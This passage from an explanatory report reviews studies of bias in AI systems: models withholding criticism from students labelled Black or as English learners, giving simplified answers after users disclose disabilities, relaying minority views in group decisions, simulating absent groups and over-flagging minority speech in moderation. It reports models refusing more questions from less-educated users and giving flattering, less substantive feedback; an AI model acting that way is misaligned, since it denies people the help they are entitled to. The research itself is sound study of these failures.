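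Feedback for students labelled Black used words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often, and "evidence", "claim", "specific" and "unclear" less often. A student labelled Black might read that his personal story was powerful, while a student labelled White might read that he should cite more evidence from the article. Feedback for girls used "love", "wonderful" and "empathy" more often, and one model explained how volunteering could benefit "girls like us". Students labelled unmotivated got cheerful invitations beginning with "let's", while those labelled motivated got requests to clarify and rephrase.

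Tan and colleagues interpret much of this as feedback withholding, which means giving less substantive criticism to members of some groups for work of the same quality. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of word lists and quoted examples. The researchers did not count the criticisms in each set of comments or ask teachers to rate how useful they were. The lists also don't fully fit this interpretation, because "good" became rarer under the label "Black" too. So did "spelling" and "grammar", which means these students may have been spared some trivial corrections along with the useful ones.

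To measure the size of the shifts, the researchers calculated what share of the feedback was made up of each label's twenty most distinctive words, leaving out common function words and words specific to the essay topics.

| Label | Share of its marked words with no label | Rise when the prompt includes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.04% | 1.87 points |
| Hispanic | 1.71% | 2.01 points |
| Asian | 2.45% | 1.44 points |
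| Female | 6.08% | 0.58 points |
| English learner | 4.91% | 3.83 points |
| Learning disability | 3.26% | 3.33 points |
| Low achievement | 10.61% | 2.37 points |
| Unmotivated | 5.80% | 4.26 points |

For the label "Black", the share nearly tripled, from about one word in a hundred to about three. Some rise was almost inevitable because the researchers chose the twenty words from the same feedback in which they counted them, so only the size of the rise is informative. The racial lists also depended heavily on the essay topic. The top words for a given identity label overlapped by only 24–38% between the two assignments, compared with 63–72% for labels about achievement, learning needs or motivation. The list of words for Black students therefore partly reflects the topic of the essays it came from, community service.

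The label "White" also increased identity language, raising the share of words marked for Black students by 0.35 points and for Hispanic students by 0.31. Any mention of race seems to make these models write about identity, but much more so when the race is not White.

Not every disadvantaged group got more praise. Low achievers received brief, stern comments about spelling. English learners received reminders about capital letters, apostrophes and verb tenses, while words such as "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became rarer. A count of criticisms would have suggested that English learners were getting plenty of attention, but like the overpraised students, they got less discussion of their ideas. When the same essays carried no label, the comments dealt more with structure and evidence, so the mistakes themselves do not explain the difference. Some of it can be defended as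 adaptation, since a person learning English may want more help with grammar.

Mei Tan, the study's lead author, told The Hechinger Report that the feedback for unlabelled pupils was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Giving every pupil that kind of feedback would remove the differences between groups, but the comments still wouldn't be very good.

### How far the labels explain the result

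Tan and colleagues' prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", and the next sentence might state that the student was Black. A human teacher given that instruction would probably also assume that the student's race was meant to matter. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of explanations in science and engineering, goes further and asks for an answer "suitable for this student's background". These experiments show how models respond when asked to adapt to a label. This is realistic, because companies sell these tools on their ability to personalise, but it is different from a model reacting to an incidental detail in a profile.

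Weaker hints about identity have smaller effects, as Tan and colleagues found with names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which applications differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A school that gives its feedback tool only names may therefore see little of the problem, but one that connects the tool to pupil records listing language and disability designations is closer to the conditions of the main experiment.

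A label can matter less when the model has better evidence about the person. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models rated students for graduation planning on a four-point scale. When the prompt contained little else about the student, they rated low-income students 0.59 points lower than unlabelled ones, and affluent students 0.39 points higher. Concrete information about the student reduced the bias nearly threefold. But in Tan and colleagues' data, where the models had the student's essay, the labels often changed the wording of the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or the quality of the essay did. Perhaps a model asked to rate someone makes more use of the evidence than one asked to choose a tone.

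The results also differ by model. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, had six models comment on 600 essays, each submitted as the work of John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school and Alex at a mixed one. They measured how much the comments on the same essay differed in meaning by converting them into lists of numbers, which are closer together for texts with similar meanings. They ran 300 essays a second time with nothing changed to check how much the comments varied by chance. The comments from GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B changed clearly with the student's gender and those from GPT-5 mini changed slightly, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no reliable change.

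Du and colleagues conclude that boys got more encouragement to make their own choices, with phrases like "you could". Their figures for GPT-4o mini show only a small gap between John, who scored 28, and Emily, who scored 27.1. Alex scored lowest, at 25.5, so girls did not simply get less than everyone else.

They also swapped gendered words inside the essays. Changing male words to female ones altered the feedback from all six models, but the opposite change did not. One of their examples turns the Seagoing Cowboys, a real programme that the pupils had read about, into the Seagoing Cowgirls. Swaps like this change an essay's content, so some of the changes in feedback may be fair.

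None of these experiments involved a pupil who read the comments and revised the essay. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report she was concerned that such feedback would not push Black and Hispanic students to improve their writing. Her concern is reasonable, but we don't know how large any effect on learning would be, or whether the pupils given more praise would at least write more.

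### Teachers who hold back, and wise feedback

Human teachers also hold back criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist. Tan and colleagues cite two studies from 2012, one by Kent Harber and colleagues on overpraise, known as the positive feedback bias, and one by Alyssa Croft and Toni Schmader on feedback withholding. Other research concerns shifting standards. A teacher may write "well done" to a girl and a boy but mean "well done for a girl" when writing to the girl, so the same words express different judgements.

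A language model has no reputation to protect, so there must be a somewhat different explanation when it withholds criticism. Tan's explanation is that models pick up the habits of the people whose writing they learn from. Another possibility is that companies train models on ratings from people who prefer a warm reply when the prompt mentions a disadvantaged group. These studies tested neither explanation, and both could be true.

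The most promising alternative is what psychologists call wise feedback, which combines criticism with high standards and an assurance that the student can meet them. It responds to a problem of trust, since a Black student may wonder whether a White teacher's harsh comments reflect prejudice or whether glowing ones are just meant to be nice. In a 1999 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross, Black university students who received plain criticism suspected more bias and felt less motivated than White students did. These differences largely disappeared when the reviewer also invoked high standards and expressed confidence that the student could meet them.

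David Yeager, Cohen and colleagues tried this in a school in 2014. Teachers marked the essays of 44 seventh-grade pupils as usual, and the researchers attached a note to each. Some notes stated that the teacher had very high expectations and knew that the pupil could meet them. The others stated only that the comments were feedback. Among Black pupils, 17% of those who got the neutral note chose to revise their essay, compared with about 70% of those who got the high-expectations note. White pupils also revised more often with the high-expectations note, but the difference was smaller. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each group had so few pupils.

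The notes worked alongside real criticism, which the comments to Black students in Tan and colleagues' experiment seem to have lacked. An assistant that adds "I know you can do this" to empty praise would copy the less important half of the method. It is also unclear whether the assurance works when it comes from a machine. A teacher who expresses confidence has read the pupil's earlier work and could have said otherwise, but a pupil may soon notice that everyone gets the same message from the software.

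### Expert questions after a disability disclosure

Assistants can hold back when they answer questions as well as when they comment on essays. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined whether models give less technical answers to people who disclose a disability. They call this treatment "epistemic infantilization", drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that failing to take people seriously as knowers can wrong them.

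The researchers gathered 500 questions in ten subjects, up to graduate level, from standard curricula, public benchmarks and experts' recommendations. They tested five open models: GPT-OSS, Mistral-14B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered every question once with no disclosure and once after each of 26 disclosures. Ten disclosures were a single sentence before the question, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." The other 16 were exchanges about a practical problem, such as configuring a screen reader, that came before the technical question in the same conversation. This gave 65,000 pairs of answers.

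Their most striking example is a request to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which economists use to price options. When the user had disclosed nothing, the assistant set up a hedged portfolio, applied Itô's lemma (a rule for calculus with random processes), and derived the equation and its solution. In the other conversation, the user had first asked how to make the screen reader JAWS read code properly. The assistant answered the same request by explaining what an option is and comparing it to an insurance policy. It gave no equations, but offered to go through the mathematics if the user wished. This answer meets all four conditions for patronising help. The user had asked for a derivation, had disclosed only how they read, and would have to ask again to get the derivation.

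Not every pair showed this difference. When a user asked for help with voice-controlled coding and then asked how a class of blood-pressure drugs works, the answer was as technical as the one given without a disclosure.

To score the pairs, the researchers combined four kinds of lost content:

Content loss = 0.45 × notation loss + 0.30 × coverage loss + 0.15 × terminology loss + 0.10 × reasoning-word loss

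Notation loss is the fall in the density of equations, Greek letters and similar symbols. Coverage loss is the share of rigorous sentences in the undisclosed answer with no close match in the other one. Terminology loss concerns specialist terms, and reasoning-word loss concerns words such as "therefore". A separate tone score rises when the second answer has more analogies, more simplifying phrases or more unrequested offers to adjust the level. The overall index is then:

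Infantilization index = 0.60 × content loss + 0.40 × tone score

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Content loss averaged 0.340 (95% confidence interval 0.301 to 0.387), and the overall index averaged 0.229. The Black–Scholes pair scored 0.68 and the blood-pressure pair 0.04. Physics had the highest average index, at 0.348, and medicine the lowest, at 0.126. Among the models, Gemma averaged 0.263 and GPT-OSS 0.160.

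### Why chance inflates the index

These averages are hard to interpret, because the losses cannot fall below zero. The formula for notation loss, for example, is:

Notation loss = max(0, 1 − density after disclosure / density without disclosure)

Suppose a model answers the same question twice with no disclosure either time, and one answer happens to have twice the notation density of the other. If the denser answer is the baseline, the loss is 0.5. If the sparser one is, the formula gives −1, which the floor raises to 0. The average loss is 0.25, although nothing about the user has changed.

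The other components have the same problem. Two answers to one question rarely match sentence for sentence, so some coverage loss is expected, and the tone score counts only increases. Upadhyay and colleagues generated one answer per condition, at a setting that lets the wording vary between runs. They acknowledge that this mixes the effect of identity with sampling noise and suggest that averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. Averaging removes noise that can raise or lower a score, but these components cannot go below zero, so the noise only adds to the score.

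A confidence interval that excludes zero is therefore little evidence that the disclosure had an effect, since a model that ignored it would also score above zero. Scoring pairs of answers generated without the disclosure against each other, and subtracting the result, would correct for this. The paper's supplement does not include this comparison. It reports a test of 1,000 random sets of weights, in which the most affected subject was always physics, mathematics or art, but that test does not measure how much answers vary without the disclosure.

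The reported figures for coverage loss also conflict. The average is 0.695 in the main results, but the mean of the ten subject averages is about 0.43, and only art's average exceeds 0.695.

The researchers also calculated a standard reading grade for each answer, which does not depend on the floor because it can go up as well as down. It fell by an average of 0.86 of a school grade after a disclosure, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.21. Chance alone would not produce a consistent fall, so some simplification is probably real, though it looks modest on this measure. Reading grade is a crude measure, because an answer can lose its equations and keep its long sentences. In the Black–Scholes pair, almost all the notation disappeared, but the grade fell by only 2.4.

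Human ratings showed the same pattern. A hundred students and professionals with relevant backgrounds made 300 comparisons without knowing which answer followed a disclosure. They chose the answer given without a disclosure as providing better access to the knowledge in 82.4% of comparisons, and the answer given after one in 3.6%. The paper does not explain how the researchers selected the pairs, so the difference may not reflect typical answers. The raters also did not know that a user might need a particular format.

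The notation score counts symbols and formatting commands, so an answer that spells out every formula in plain text for a screen reader would lose points even if it omitted no step. When Upadhyay and colleagues removed this component, losses remained in every subject, but physics went from the largest loss to the seventh largest. Much of the apparent harm in physics may therefore be a change of notation, which could be an accommodation in some answers and a loss in others.

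It is also uncertain how much of the change comes from disability. The undisclosed condition lacked the earlier exchange about a screen reader, and a chat about a broken printer might also make the next answer more conversational. The type of disability made no reliable difference to content loss, with a gap of 0.013 between cognitive disabilities and sensory or motor ones. Models may react to all disabilities in the same way, or the score may be largely chance variation. Disclosing a cognitive disability did lead to a somewhat more patronising tone, but a few of those prompts asked for small steps or literal instructions, so the simpler language was partly requested.

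### Poor help and newer models

Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, tested more models but compared questions that differ in content. They put 234 neutral questions to 21 models, along with versions that mention each of nine types of disability. For example, one neutral question is how to start a successful podcast, and one of its variants is how to start one as a creator with genetic and developmental disorders. Another model graded the answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

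GPT-4o's grade was at least 5% lower on 49% of the disability questions than on their neutral counterparts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was at least 5% lower on 29%. These percentages include some ordinary variation, because the method counts lower grades but not higher ones. But all 21 models had lower average grades on the disability questions. The disability question in a pair is often harder, since a good answer needs everything the neutral question requires plus knowledge of a disability. Even so, some mistakes were obvious, such as recommending captions to blind people and screen readers to deaf people.

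Such advice is bad, but not necessarily patronising. A model that confuses two disabilities lacks information, whereas one that leaves out a derivation could have supplied it. Better information about assistive technology would therefore help with the confusion but do little about the omission. *AccessEval* also scored tone, but a question about an impairment naturally brings words such as "difficulty" into the answer, so a less positive tone is weak evidence of a worse attitude.

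Patronising language can also accompany a refusal to help. NDTV describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 refused more questions from users who were less educated, had weaker English or came from outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus declined 11% of questions from such users, and the researchers also recorded frequent patronising language towards the less educated ones. Unlike a refused user, someone who receives a smooth explanation without the equations may not know that anything is missing.

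All of these models are old, and none of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Upadhyay and colleagues did test GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, in five versions altogether, and found simplified answers there too. But they used only 66 combinations of question and disclosure, which they picked because the open models did badly on them. This test can show that the fault exists in newer systems, but not how common it is. Newer models may not all behave alike, since half of the models Du and colleagues tested ignored an explicit statement of gender.

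Where the fault does occur, Upadhyay and colleagues call the burden on disabled users an "inclusion tax": a user must ask again for the full answer, hide her disability, or accept less. She cannot always hide it, because the sentence that reveals it may also be what gets her a readable format. The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed already compromise by stating what they need without giving their diagnosis. A blind physicist can ask for equations that a screen reader can handle, with every step included. She would then probably get the derivation, but she would have to write an instruction that her sighted colleagues never have to think about.

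## Tokenistic support in group decisions

A blind physicist who gets the full derivation can use it without anyone's agreement, but a contribution to a group decision only matters if other people take notice of it. Mara's assistant displayed her warning about the lost records prominently, but her manager had already fixed the launch date.

### Tokens, visibility and influence

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter gave the word "token" much of its present meaning. She studied a large corporation that had begun to bring women into management. *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (Kanter, 1977) analyses "skewed" groups, where one type of person greatly outnumbers another. *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (Zimmer, 1988) describes these groups as having a ratio of up to 85 to 15, and quotes Kanter's remark that the majority often treated tokens "as symbols rather than as individuals".

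Kanter described three consequences of being a token. Tokens feel pressure to perform because everyone watches them closely. The majority exaggerates its differences from them, which isolates them. People also reinterpret what tokens do to fit a stereotype, and at the corporation they cast women as the mother, the pet, the seductress or the iron maiden. Many of these women also had little authority, but Kanter treated that as a separate problem. In her view, scarcity alone was enough to make someone a token, and a lone man among women would have much the same experience.

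Zimmer doubted this. One of the few tests available in 1988, a study of public school teachers, found that tokens suffered when their group had lower status than their colleagues' group, but not when it had higher status. Zimmer concluded that power and sexism matter more than proportions, and that hiring more women would not by itself give them equal conditions. A later study of academics, *Tokens in the Tower*, also found little effect of sex ratios in its first comparison. The exception was that both men and women saw women as more similar to one another than men were, especially where women were scarcer.

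Zimmer's point matters for assistants because software can change people's visibility far more easily than their authority. An assistant can highlight Mara's remarks in a second, but this gives her no say over the launch date.

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways American city programmes involved poor residents on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She called the middle rungs "tokenism", where officials inform people, consult them or give them a few seats on a board, but keep the decision to themselves. In Providence, for example, black representatives pointed out that a plan put four of six playgrounds in the white half of a neighbourhood. An official replied with a long technical explanation. Most of the residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan.

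Consultation can still have an effect. Shopkeepers in Denver overcharged poor residents, so planners assumed that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

The two cases suggest testing for tokenistic support by asking whether the decision, or at least the group's reasons for it, would have been different if the minority had said something different. The answer is yes for Denver and no for Mara's meeting. The test is hard to apply to a single decision, because someone who loses an argument may still have had a fair hearing. It works better over many decisions, where one can check whether the minority's view ever prevails and whether the support makes that more likely.

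### The case for letting an AI speak

The argument for having an AI speak for an outnumbered person has three premises: that speaking up is risky for her, that an AI can voice her view without exposing her to that risk, and that the group will weigh the view as if a person had voiced it.

Older remedies have known weaknesses. A group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing opinion, but the advocate often doesn't believe the objections, may become unpopular for making them, and can only guess at views that nobody has voiced. An anonymous suggestion box lets real dissenters contribute, but it reveals that somebody disagrees, and in a small group people can often tell who holds an unusual opinion.

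An AI devil's advocate can object to a group's decision without risking a promotion. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues built one with a language model in 2024, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, proposed adding a private channel. A hesitant member would message the AI, which would reword her objection and post it as its own. They expected this to make her feel safer and to give her view a neutral but effective outlet, partly because people tend to treat computers as social actors. The research they cited was mixed. Some groups had relied too much on what an AI told them, while in another study an AI with nominally equal standing stayed on the margins of the discussion.

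### The experiment

Lee and colleagues then tested the design on 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of four. Chance decided which three members of each group were "seniors" and which one was the "junior". The seniors heard that they could award extra pay, and the junior heard that her pay depended on their evaluation. (Everyone received the same amount in the end.)

Each group held two twenty-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote to team leader and one about which contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and ratings afterwards confirmed that their preferences differed as intended. One discussion had no AI. In the other, half the groups had an AI that only produced counterarguments, and half had one that also relayed the junior's messages.

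The AI ran on GPT-4o, a now old model, and spoke about once every eight messages. It summarised the emerging majority opinion, expressed some agreement, and then gently questioned it. In the relay version, it first checked whether the junior had sent it a private message. If she had, it reworded the message as its own opinion, and if not, it produced a counterargument as usual. Everybody could see which messages came from the AI, but only the junior knew that some of them might be hers. The AI's own counterarguments were kept in deliberately, because if it had spoken only when she messaged it, it would have given her away.

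After each discussion, participants rated a series of statements from 1 to 7. The table gives the juniors' average ratings.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | Relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
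| Influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |

Relaying made juniors feel worse on all of these measures. They felt less psychologically safe than with no AI, and their sense of influence fell by more than a point. Relaying made little difference to seniors, whose psychological safety averaged 5.78 with no AI and 5.81 with relayed messages.

### Did speaking through the AI remove the risk?

Without an AI, juniors rated their psychological safety about a point and a half lower than seniors did, which supports the premise that speaking felt risky. They still sent about 15 messages each, the same as the seniors. Message counts don't measure what juniors held back, but the experiment is more about unease in speaking than about silence.

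It is harder to judge whether the AI removed the risk. Psychological safety was measured by agreement with a single statement, "I feel comfortable expressing my opinions in this group." A junior could disagree because she feared the seniors or because they had just ignored her, and the interviews mostly support the second explanation. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for her opinion and was "a little intimidated" when it didn't. So relaying her opinion through the AI may have hidden her identity well enough but still discouraged her. It is unknown whether the seniors guessed who was behind the messages, though one remarked that somebody seemed to be on the junior's side.

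Relaying also made extra work for juniors. They had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait for its next turn, by which time the group might have moved on. One complained that the AI made her idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

The weakest premise was that the group would weigh the AI's words like a person's. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and another said the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a position paper from the same project, reports that about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference across all conditions. That figure alone does not prove that anyone treated the juniors unfairly, since each was outnumbered three to one.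 But when the three seniors already agreed, the junior could affect the outcome only by persuading one of them, and the relay presented her arguments through an AI that some seniors had decided not to listen to.

### Why the seniors discounted the messages

Prejudice against machines may be part of the explanation, but the seniors also had a better reason. When a colleague who usually goes along with the group objects to a plan, her objection is a reason to look again even before she explains it, because she probably would not have spoken up against a sound plan. An AI that objects every eight messages would have objected to a sound plan too, so its objection deserves only as much weight as the argument it contains. A polite question such as "What do you think about this?" contains little argument.

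Some seniors said that the AI kept no steady position and seemed to argue against whatever the group currently thought, which is more or less what it was instructed to do. A junior's sincere objection appeared among the AI's own arguments, under the same label.

The problem lies in the design as well as the wording. The automatic counterarguments protected the junior because nobody could tell them from hers, but this also hid the fact that someone in the room held her view. The seniors might have taken the messages more seriously if they had known that some came from a member, but with only one junior present, they would also have known whom to suspect.

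The seniors could also ignore the AI in the counterargument version, but there it wasn't passing on anyone's opinion, so a junior lost nothing when they did. If the group dismisses her own reworded message, she learns what her colleagues think of her idea when they don't know it is hers. She also can't get credit if the idea proves right. If the new database does lose customer records, Mara will want it on record that she gave the warning.

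### Feeling better without having more say

The counterarguments seem to have been the successful part of the experiment. Juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the process and the outcome, and one described the atmosphere as "more fluid". The counterarguments had made disagreement seem normal, which has some value in itself.

But the rise in the juniors' sense of influence, from 3.54 to 4.08, was too small to distinguish from chance, and there is no sign that decisions changed. By the test used for Denver and Providence, this support may also have been tokenistic, in a more agreeable form. A company that surveyed only satisfaction would count it as a success. To find out whether the support gave juniors influence, researchers would have to compare how often the junior's option won with and without the AI. This experiment is too small for that comparison, because it included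 only 48 decisions, about ten of which went against the seniors.

Lee and colleagues suggest requiring groups to respond to a counterargument before they vote, for instance with a short reply from each member. This would make the counterargument harder to ignore, but the replies could become a formality, with members writing "noted" without considering it.

### How far the result reaches

Only about twelve juniors experienced each version of the AI. It helps that each also took part in a discussion without AI, so the analysis could compare people with themselves. But juniors' ratings varied about twice as much as seniors', and the statistical model assumed the same random variation for both, so it may overstate the precision of the juniors' results. The harm from relaying is probably real, since it appears on so many measures and fits what people said in interviews, but its size is uncertain.

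The evidence that relaying increased participation is much weaker. Juniors did not send more messages. They typed more, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

No one compared the same message under an AI's name and a person's name, so the evidence that the AI label led people to discount the message comes from interviews. The roles were also artificial, so a junior who lost the twenty-minute argument about an imaginary contractor did not have to work with the seniors afterwards. Real stakes could make the protection more valuable, or make being ignored more painful.

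The juniors were a dissenting minority, and nobody knew their race, gender or whether they were disabled. This matters because people can also discount an argument when they know who made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara's colleagues give an argument half its proper weight when it comes from her, because she is deaf, and a third when it comes from an AI. She would then do better to speak for herself. If they gave her arguments only a tenth of their proper weight, the AI would serve her better, at least for that decision. The experiment didn't measure this kind of discounting, so it can't show which case is more common.

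Relaying is easiest to justify in a workplace where open dissent ends careers. There, a message with a small chance of being heard is better than silence, and Lee and colleagues leave room for this use. Lee and Lee add that the organisations that most need such a system may be the least likely to install it. Those that do may use it to serve the majority, for example by letting senior staff rehearse their case against a machine that cannot insist on an answer.

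### Simulated people in place of real ones

An AI can also represent people who are absent from the discussion. Companies sell "synthetic users", language models that answer questions as a member of some group would. These appeal most when the group is hard to reach. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) point out that one wave of a major American opinion survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans, whereas a model can produce a thousand imitations of them almost for free.

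These simulations have defensible uses. The method in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates fifty simulated people and checks their reasoning for signs that they have misunderstood a question, so researchers can fix it before real people answer. The real people still take part, so nobody loses a say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, also accept that simulation may be justifiable when a study would otherwise cost too much or its content would distress participants.

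Their own experiment shows what can go wrong when simulation replaces people. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States and from four 2023 models, which they told to speak as a member of one of sixteen groups. Some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they did not belong to, so the researchers could check whether the models sounded more like the group or like outsiders imitating it.

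When the models were asked what it is like to belong to a group, their portrayals of people with impaired vision were significantly closer to how outsiders portray them than to how members portray themselves in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", as if eyesight were the main influence on that person's politics. This is probably because text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders, while members seldom mention their identity when writing about other subjects.

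The models also gave less varied answers than real members of the groups did. Across a hundred answers to a question with five possible positions, GPT-4 typically used only three. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so unusual opinions tend to disappear. Making GPT-4's output more random did not solve this, because the output became incoherent before it became as varied as people's answers.

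In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerate how much identity determines opinion, a pattern the researchers call the opposite of flattening. In real American survey data, for instance, people's political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to about 67%.

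The two findings are compatible, and a little arithmetic shows why. The share of variation that group membership explains is

share = B / (B + W)

where B is the variation between groups and W is the variation within them. If B is 1.5 and W is 98.5, the share is 1.5%. Now suppose a model doubles the gap between the groups, which multiplies B by four to give 6, and flattens each group until W is only 3. The share is then 6/9, or 67%. A model that makes all conservatives sound alike and all liberals sound alike will also make politics look decisive.

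People belong to several groups at once, but current models seem not to account for this. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, against survey answers from real people. Each identity in a prompt produced characteristic errors in a model's answers. If a model took account of both "Black" and "Republican", its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the two sets of errors added together. But in 75–82% of cases, depending on the model, the errors were closer to one set alone than to the two combined.

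Random variation accounts for part of that, so they worked out what the figure would be in two artificial cases. It would be 40.3% for a model that combined both identities perfectly and 84.3% for one that used only one. GPT-4o-mini's 78.4% is therefore 87% of the way towards using only one:

(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) ≈ 0.87

Telling models to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, did not help. They most consistently dropped race and religion, the identities that had the strongest influence on real people's opinions. A thousand simulated Black Republicans may therefore answer mostly as Republicans. Their answers are not independent opinions either, because more answers from one model are just repeated samples from one system, as *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) notes.

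*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that a person's stated identity had hardly any effect on a model's answers. Replacing the entire identity moved the answers by less than 2% of the size of the model's error, and race had the weakest effect. This is hard to reconcile with the exaggerated differences Chen and colleagues found, unless the result depends heavily on the model and on which trait the prompt mentions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did find that models exaggerate the effects of party and gender much more than those of race and religion. The disagreement is a reason for caution when a team is deciding whether to consult real people, since the team would not know in advance whether a model would exaggerate the effects of identity or understate them.

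Better models may fix some of these errors, but even a perfect simulation would give the people it simulates no influence over the decision. If deaf people changed their minds about a captioning tool, a simulated panel would keep giving the same answers until someone retrained it. Nor would it point out that the company had asked the wrong question, as the residents of Denver in effect did. A small team that can't afford any consultation may still learn something useful from simulated users, but the exercise becomes tokenistic when the team reports that it has heard from deaf customers.

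### A mentor in place of a sponsor

People in an organisation often gain influence through someone who already has it. A mentor gives advice, while a sponsor uses her own standing to help someone else, for instance by recommending him for a promotion when he is not in the room. Someone with plenty of mentors and no sponsor will know how to prepare for a senior job, but nobody will recommend him for one.

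An AI mentor can supply much of the advice. It is available at any hour, and newcomers can keep asking it basic questions without looking foolish. This helps people with no contacts to ask the most, and it might leave experienced colleagues more time for work only they can do. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this among 15 mentors and administrators of Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced developers of free software. AI helped with onboarding, coordination and first reviews of code.

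But mentors also had to spend more time checking newcomers' work, because AI had made it weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do. One mentor accepted an applicant whose "proposal looked correct" and later discovered that the person could not use Git, a basic tool for managing code. Another asked contributors to explain their changes and received explanations written by AI. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up with the work.

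Xing and colleagues' findings suggest a risk for people without connections, although the study did not examine sponsorship or minorities and included no interviews with newcomers. People need evidence that a stranger is good before they will vouch for her, and for many outsiders the best evidence was their work. One mentor said that entry tasks no longer distinguished applicants well, so his organisation had to meet people in person more often. That favours applicants who can travel or who make a good impression in conversation. If everyone uses AI help, a talented newcomer could find it harder to get a sponsor, even while the help makes her better at the job.

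An AI could recommend people for promotion, and some employers may let it. But its recommendation would differ from a sponsor's. Colleagues listen to a sponsor partly because she loses some credibility if she backs the wrong person. The seniors who ignored the AI in the Korean experiment would have little reason to listen when it praised a junior colleague.

Whether an AI mentor is tokenistic depends on what it replaces. If nobody at Mara's company had a mentor before, the AI is a new source of advice. But if her seven colleagues have lunch with the technical director every month and she gets a chatbot instead, the company can report that all eight engineers receive mentoring, even though the director will know only the other seven when he chooses the next team leader.

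## Moderation that removes the speech of the people it protects

When a moderation filter removes a post, other members never read it, whereas the seniors who ignored the AI in the Korean experiment had at least read the junior's argument. The writer may not learn why the post disappeared. Platforms run these filters largely to protect people from abuse, and many of those people belong to minorities. But the filters also remove harmless posts, often at a higher rate when the posts are by or about minorities.

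Researchers measure the mistake by the false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that a moderation system flags. The same filter can have very different rates for two groups, even if its builders didn't intend that.

### From a label to a deleted post

To build a conventional filter, developers collect thousands of posts and pay people to label each one abusive or acceptable. The labellers usually see only the text, not the writer's profile, the audience or the earlier conversation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) uses an invented message, "don't tell your mum about our chats", to show why this context matters. The message may be part of an attempt to groom a 13-year-old if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from the child's older sibling, who is planning a surprise present.

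Developers then train a model to predict the labels. The model learns to give higher scores to posts containing words that are common in abusive posts. These include insults, but also words such as "gay" and "black", because people who write hateful posts usually mention the group they hate. Dialect spellings and grammar can also raise the score if labellers from outside the community mistook them for rudeness.

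The model scores each new post without taking account of who is speaking, and the platform chooses a threshold above which it acts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways platforms use the score. Some use it to guide human moderators, and some send moderators only the posts close to the threshold. A blog with no staff may let the software delete everything above the threshold. Platforms can also hold a post back, attach a warning or stop recommending it.

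In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. They swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. The services often relied on the group names themselves. In one test set of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 harmless ones. This shows that a filter can react almost entirely to the topic, but the figure is a poor guide to Google's performance today because a language model wrote many of the statements and the service may have changed since.

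### The dialect penalty

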